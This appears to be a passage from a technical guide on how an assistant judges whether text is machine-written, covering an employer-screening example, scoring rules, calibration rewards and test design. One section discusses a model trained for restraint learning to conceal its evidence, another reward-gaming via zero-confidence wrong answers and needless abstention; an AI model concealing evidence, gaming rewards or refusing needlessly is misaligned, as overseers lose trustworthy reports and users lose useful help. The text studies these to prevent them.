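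> This text doesn't appear earlier in our conversation, and I have no record of other people's chats. The style looks machine-written, but it doesn't reliably show which model wrote it. If you think it came from your own account, you could search your chat history for an unusual sentence from it. If you suspect somebody, you could talk to them about how they wrote it, because a chatbot's "yes" wouldn't be proof.

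If the assistant can search the user's past chats, it should offer to do so. A match would be far better evidence than style, but it would only show that the text had appeared in a past chat, since the user could have pasted it in. If the text looks human-written, the assistant should not suggest who wrote it.

### An employer screening hundreds of applications

An employer uploads 400 cover letters and asks the assistant to remove the ones AI wrote. The assistant can read the letters but can't question the applicants. Suppose that half of the letters are machine-written and that the assistant catches 90% of those, while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It flags 190 letters, 180 correctly and ten wrongly. About 95% of the flags are right, which is below the 98% threshold, and ten applicants who wrote their own letters lose their chance of the job without learning why. If other employers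 use the same assistant, the same people may be rejected each time for the same quirks of style.

A lower error rate wouldn't make this a good filter. With 1% false positives, 99% of the flags would be right, but the threshold depends on M, the harm done by a miss. For many jobs, hiring someone who had help with a cover letter does no harm. As M approaches zero, the threshold approaches 100%, and no detector is good enough. The employer would also be rejecting half of the applicants for something that may have nothing to do with how well they would do the work.

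The assistant should therefore decline to sort the applicants this way, explain why, and offer something more useful:

> Removing these letters would be unfair to some applicants and probably wouldn't find you better ones. If half of the letters are human-written and the check wrongly flags 5% of those, you'd reject about ten honest people without giving them a chance to respond. If the job requires people to write without AI, I suggest telling applicants and giving everyone on the shortlist a short supervised writing task. Otherwise, I suggest judging the letters on what they say about each person's experience. I can help you write the task or criteria to apply to everyone.

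The employer may have a legitimate reason to ask how common machine writing is among the letters, perhaps to decide whether cover letters are still worth requesting. The assistant can estimate that without passing judgment on any applicant, as long as somebody has measured its error rates on similar letters. The estimate is

$$\text{share machine-written}=\frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{detection rate}-\text{false-positive rate}}$$

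With 190 of 400 letters flagged, the estimated machine-written share is (0.475 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 50%. The assistant can tell the employer that about half of the letters are machine-written without naming anyone.

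## How to train and test an assistant for restrained judgments

Ordinary tests reward a language model for guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, "I can't tell" never scores better than a guess, however weak the evidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. A developer who uses such scores to choose between versions of an assistant will tend to choose one that always gives a verdict.

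### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence target, t, in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, a target of 90% gives 9, and a target of 98% gives 49.

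The penalty is the same ratio of costs that sets the threshold for an accusation. A developer who thinks a false accusation is 49 times as bad as a miss has already chosen a target of 98%. Applied unchanged, though, the rule would also charge 49 points for calling a machine-written essay human, and the assistant would hardly ever clear anyone. The two verdicts need different penalties, for example:

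| Assistant's answer | Machine-written text | Human-written text |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | +1 | −49 |
| "Human" | −4 | +1 |
| "I can't tell" | 0 | 0 |

With these scores, answering "AI" has a positive expected score only when the probability of machine authorship is above 98%, and answering "human" only when it is below 20%. The penalties of 49 for a wrong "AI" and 4 for a wrong "human" are both value judgments.

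Models don't follow such rules well when a prompt merely states them. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same researchers gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more questions as the target rose, but with a penalty of 3 or 9, each would have scored higher by declining every question.

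Small open models do worse. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a target of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The option to abstain changed the models' behavior, but the target had almost no effect. A developer who saw only the 91% rate might wrongly conclude that the assistant had become careful.

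Moon also tried having a program, rather than the model, decide whether to release an answer. The program asked the model whether its answer was correct, adjusted the resulting probability using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the probability exceeded a target. At a 50% target, it released 46% of answers, and 71% of those were right. At 75%, it released 17%, of which 82% were right, and at 90%, it released 4%, of which 89% were right. An assistant could handle authorship verdicts this way, but the probabilities would have to be adjusted using texts similar to the ones it will judge. When Moon adjusted the probabilities on one set of questions and used them on a harder set, the program did worse at the 75% target than if it had released nothing.

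A model trained directly to follow the target did so unreliably. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on targets of 50% and 90%, and it answered fewer questions at a target of 30%, which it hadn't been trained on, than at the stricter 50%. Training on four targets corrected this. But with either version, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to questions with a 75% target raised the share it answered from a few per cent to more than 90%. An assistant trained like this might withhold a weak accusation from one teacher but make it to another who asked for a short answer.

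### Rewards for honest percentages

A model can also learn to state a probability and leave the threshold to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Each answer came with a stated confidence q, from 0 to 1, and earned

$$\text{reward}=z-(q-z)^2$$

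where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from what happened. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. A model that says 95% earns 0.43 on average, one that says 50% earns 0.45, and one that says 70% earns 0.49, the most available. In general an honest model earns p², so it also pays to find the answer most likely to be right.

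Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on factual questions, some with the necessary evidence removed. After ordinary training for right answers, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 37 percentage points. With the new reward it was 3, and accuracy hardly changed (62% instead of 63%). On mathematics the gap fell from 26 points to 10. On six kinds of question that the factual training hadn't covered, it was 46 points after ordinary training and 21 with the new reward. An assistant trained to be calibrated on factual questions therefore needs a separate test of its calibration when it judges whether essays were machine-written.

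A badly chosen reward can teach a model to give wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models with several rewards in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. When the reward was the Brier score alone, one model almost stopped giving right answers, because a wrong answer with zero confidence gets a perfect Brier score. Even when right answers also earned a point, doubling the weight of the Brier term cut accuracy on one set of hard questions from 20% to 10%. Some replies were just "Unknown", with zero confidence.

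When judging authorship, a model that gives a verdict and its confidence in that verdict can score well on calibration by calling an obviously machine-written essay human with 0% confidence. A simple fix is to require the probability that a machine wrote the text instead. The model then has no separate verdict to get wrong on purpose, so the Brier score alone is enough.

The Brier score still treats false accusations and misses alike. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, offer a score that can be adapted to treat them differently. They imagine users with every possible target from 0 to 1, apply the penalty rule to each, and average the results. They designed it for the claim "this answer is right". If the claim is "a machine wrote this text", a stated probability q earns q when the claim is true and q + ln(1 − q) when a person wrote the text. The expected score is

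$$q+(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

which is highest when q equals the true probability p, so honesty still pays best. But the two mistakes no longer cost the same. The table gives the points that each loses compared with a perfect estimate.

| Estimate that a machine wrote the text | Actual writer | Brier score | Wu and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Person | 0.81 | 1.40 |
| 10% | Machine | 0.81 | 0.90 |
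| 99% | Person | 0.98 | 3.62 |
| 1% | Machine | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The Brier score penalizes a false accusation made with 99% confidence only slightly more than one made with 90%, while the other score penalizes it much more. Tan and colleagues prove that a developer can also give some targets more weight than others without rewarding dishonest probabilities. Giving high targets more weight further increases the penalty for overconfidence.

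Harsher rewards can also reduce accuracy. One of the harsher rewards Tan and colleagues tested has the same formula as Wu's score. It generally left models less overconfident than a reward for right answers alone, but it cut one model's accuracy on the easy problems in one mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

A reward may also fail to change the confidence a model states. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to use Damani's method on a 14-billion-parameter model. Over 437 training steps, the model's average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests why this can happen. Reinforcement learning works only on answers the model produces, so a model that always states about 92% confidence gets no signal that stating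 60% would have brought a higher reward.

The first team had tuned these runs only lightly. It got better results by using examples to train the model to state the confidence its internal states indicated, which left an average gap of 3 points on familiar questions. This approach seems promising for judging authorship, because Laubrock's German experiment found that small models represented the difference between human and machine text internally much better than they reported it. But the training texts would have to be varied, because training on his 2,000 labelled judgments of news made a model worse at judging chat messages.

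None of these reward studies trained a model to judge authorship, so their results show what the methods can do but don't predict how an assistant would treat a student's essay.

### Does restraint teach concealment?

A serious objection to training restraint by rewarding vague answers is that it could teach a model to be dishonest. If graders reward "I can't tell" whenever a user might accuse somebody, the model earns points for that answer even when its internal states strongly indicate machine writing. A teacher couldn't know whether the model was uncertain or had just been trained to say so, and the model might learn to feign ignorance about other awkward subjects too.

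A developer can avoid much of the problem by training the estimate and the recommendation separately:

1. The assistant reads a text of known origin and estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote it.
2. A program scores the estimate against the true origin, using a rule under which honesty pays best.
3. The assistant then writes its advice to the user.
4. A grader who sees the request and the estimate, but not the true origin, scores whether the advice suits both.
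5. The developer repeats the process with the same text and a different user, and deducts points if the estimate changes.

The assistant now loses points in the second step for understating the evidence as well as for exaggerating it. Its advice can be cautious without hiding the evidence, because it can tell a teacher both "the wording looks machine-written" and "don't penalise the student on this alone". The grader in the fourth step shouldn't know who wrote the text, because a grader who knew would reward reckless advice whenever the student happened to be guilty.

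*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a partial precedent, a method called DCPO that trains a model's reasoning and its stated confidence separately because the two goals can conflict during training. But both scores still change the same network, so pressure for cautious advice could affect the estimates.

A developer can test for such a leak by asking about the same essay twice, first out of stated curiosity and then for a disciplinary hearing. If the estimate drops from 90% to 60% for the hearing, the stakes are changing the estimate, because the evidence is the same. A developer with access to the model's internals can also compare the assistant's estimates with those of a linear probe. It would be suspicious if the gap between them widened after training in restraint, though a gap alone doesn't prove concealment.

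An assistant can abstain without hiding anything. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that an internal measure of confidence predicted when the open model Gemma 27B would decline a question. The model usually answered unless that measure was below about 39%.

Training an assistant not to name anonymous writers means training it to withhold a guess. It can still be honest by saying that it won't guess. If a model can identify more than half of a conference's reviewers, "I can't tell" would often be false.

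### A test with people in it

No published test seems to cover the whole behaviour. Desai and colleagues measured error rates for many models, and *Jagged Judges* measured how often models gave way to objections. Neither compared the answers given to a teacher with those given to a student, or checked whether the assistant's advice suited the stakes. A developer would have to combine their methods and add the missing checks.

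The test needs texts known to be written by humans. Writing from before ChatGPT is the easiest to collect, but a model may have seen it in training, and it can't represent current prose. The test therefore also needs new texts, which people write in a supervised room without AI and with their keystrokes recorded.

People may write differently when they know they are being observed. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared 1,999 pairs of documents, one by a writer who had seen a warning about AI detection and one by a writer who had not. They picked the warned writer's document as the human one 54% of the time. If observed essays also read as slightly more human than ordinary ones, a test that relies on them will make false accusations look rarer than they are. It would help to tell the writers that AI isn't allowed, but not to stress that a machine will judge their style.

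Results should be separate for each language, because a threshold that works in one can fail badly in another. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) set a detector's threshold for 5% false positives on English text, and the detector flagged 12% of human texts in Spanish. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a widely downloaded detector flagged 81% of human passages in Kazakh. Other detectors, with thresholds set on Kazakh text, flagged only about 1% of the human passages but missed much of the machine text. The test should also separate results by writer group and text length for the same reason.

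For texts of mixed authorship, testers need a record of what the machine changed so that they can compare the assistant's estimate with the actual share of machine wording. They must also decide beforehand which answers count as accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found that counting "mixed" verdicts as AI use made Pangram's false-positive rate much higher. Counting "parts of this may be AI-assisted" as an accusation could do the same to a chat assistant's rate.

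The assistant should then meet each text in several conversations. The table gives some of the conditions and the behaviour to look for.

| Condition | Good behaviour |
|---|---|
| A teacher, the student and a curious stranger ask about one essay | The same estimate, with different advice |
| The user objects up to ten times without new evidence | The estimate stays the same |
| The user uploads a detailed document history | The estimate moves towards human authorship |
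| The essay still contains a chatbot's offer to revise it | A clear answer that cites the sentence |
| The text is a page from a well-known Victorian novel | A clear answer that a person wrote it |
| The user asks about a passage from earlier in the chat, which the assistant wrote | "Yes" |

The last three cases are easy, and an assistant has no reason to hedge on them. They are needed because an assistant that always declined to judge would pass every test for false accusations.

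### What to measure

The false-positive rate should be reported both as a share of all human texts and as a share of the human texts the assistant judged. Suppose an assistant sees 1,000 human texts, declines to judge 900 and wrongly flags ten of the remaining 100. Its false-positive rate is 1% of all the human texts but 10% of those it judged. The first figure is the risk that a writer's text will be wrongly flagged if someone submits it. The second is how often the assistant is wrong when it does judge a human text. The results for every group should include both figures with confidence intervals.

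A *calibration curve* shows whether the assistant's stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. The tester groups the answers by stated probability and plots the share of texts in each group that a machine wrote. The high end of the curve matters most for accusations, and measuring it takes many texts. With 300 texts rated at 98%, chance alone can move the observed share by about 1.6 points either way, so 300 texts are just enough to distinguish 98% from 96%.

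The Brier score sums up the estimates in one number, where lower is better, but it should be compared with the score an assistant could get without reading the texts. If half the texts are machine-written, answering "50%" every time scores 0.25. If only a tenth are, answering "10%" every time scores 0.09.

The abstention rate is not very informative by itself, as Moon's 91% shows. To find out whether refusals are needless, a tester can ask the assistant for its best estimate on the texts it declined to judge. If those estimates are nearly always right, the assistant was withholding useful evidence. The tester should also check that the assistant recommends accusations less readily as the stakes rise, since an assistant that is equally cautious in every case may be ignoring the stakes.

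Many good answers contain no percentage, so the test has to measure the strength of the wording. Teachers could read the assistant's answers without seeing the essays, then estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote each essay and say whether they would accuse the student. If "the wording looks machine-written" makes them 95% sure and such answers are right 80% of the time, the phrase is too strong. Asking whether they would accuse the student would also measure the harm more directly than any score computed from the answer's text.

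Sorting the replies with a simple program is risky. In Moon's check against human labels, a program that recognised abstentions by set phrases graded 84% of replies correctly, while a language model graded 97% correctly. A program that looks for "I can't tell" would miss abstentions in which the assistant declines in other words, and would wrongly count replies in which the assistant says "I can't tell for certain" and then accuses the student anyway.

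### How many texts it takes

A perfect result on a small test proves little. If an assistant wrongly flags a share r of human texts, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent texts is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-r)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a detector that flags none of n human documents probably has a false-positive rate below 3/n. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 trusted human documents in Desai and colleagues' test, so its false-positive rate on such documents is probably below 0.03%. Its maker reports that it also flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays, but with so few essays the limit is 3.3%.

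To show a rate below 0.1% for a single group of writers, a tester needs about 3,000 human texts and no errors at all. A good assistant could easily fail that test. If its true rate were 0.02%, it would still make at least one error in 3,000 texts about 45% of the time. A larger test can allow for some bad luck:

| False flags allowed | Human texts needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance that an assistant with a true rate of 0.02% passes |
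|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 87% |

The tester has to choose the row before starting, because adding texts after an error until the result looks good would invalidate the 95%.

These numbers apply separately to each group of writers at each text length. Five groups at three lengths make 15 combinations, which require 45,000 human texts at 3,000 each. Measuring the detection rate takes far fewer texts, since 400 machine texts are enough to estimate a rate of 90% to within three points.

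The texts also have to be independent. If 600 students write five essays each and the assistant misjudges one student's style, it may flag all five of that student's essays. In the worst case, the 3,000 essays count as only 600, and a test with no false flags shows a false-flag rate below 0.5%.

A developer should test a threshold on different texts from those used to set it. *How Short Is Too Short?* reports a simulation of a threshold based on 1,000 human texts and meant to give 1% false positives. In most repetitions, the actual rate was between 0.5% and 1.7%.

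Few developers will collect 3,000 supervised essays from every group. It takes less work to test the strict limit on thousands of old texts and use about 300 new, supervised ones to check that it still roughly holds. If there are no errors on the 300, developers can conclude only that the error rate is below 1%. That would be enough to justify suggesting that a teacher talk to a student, but not enough to justify an accusation.
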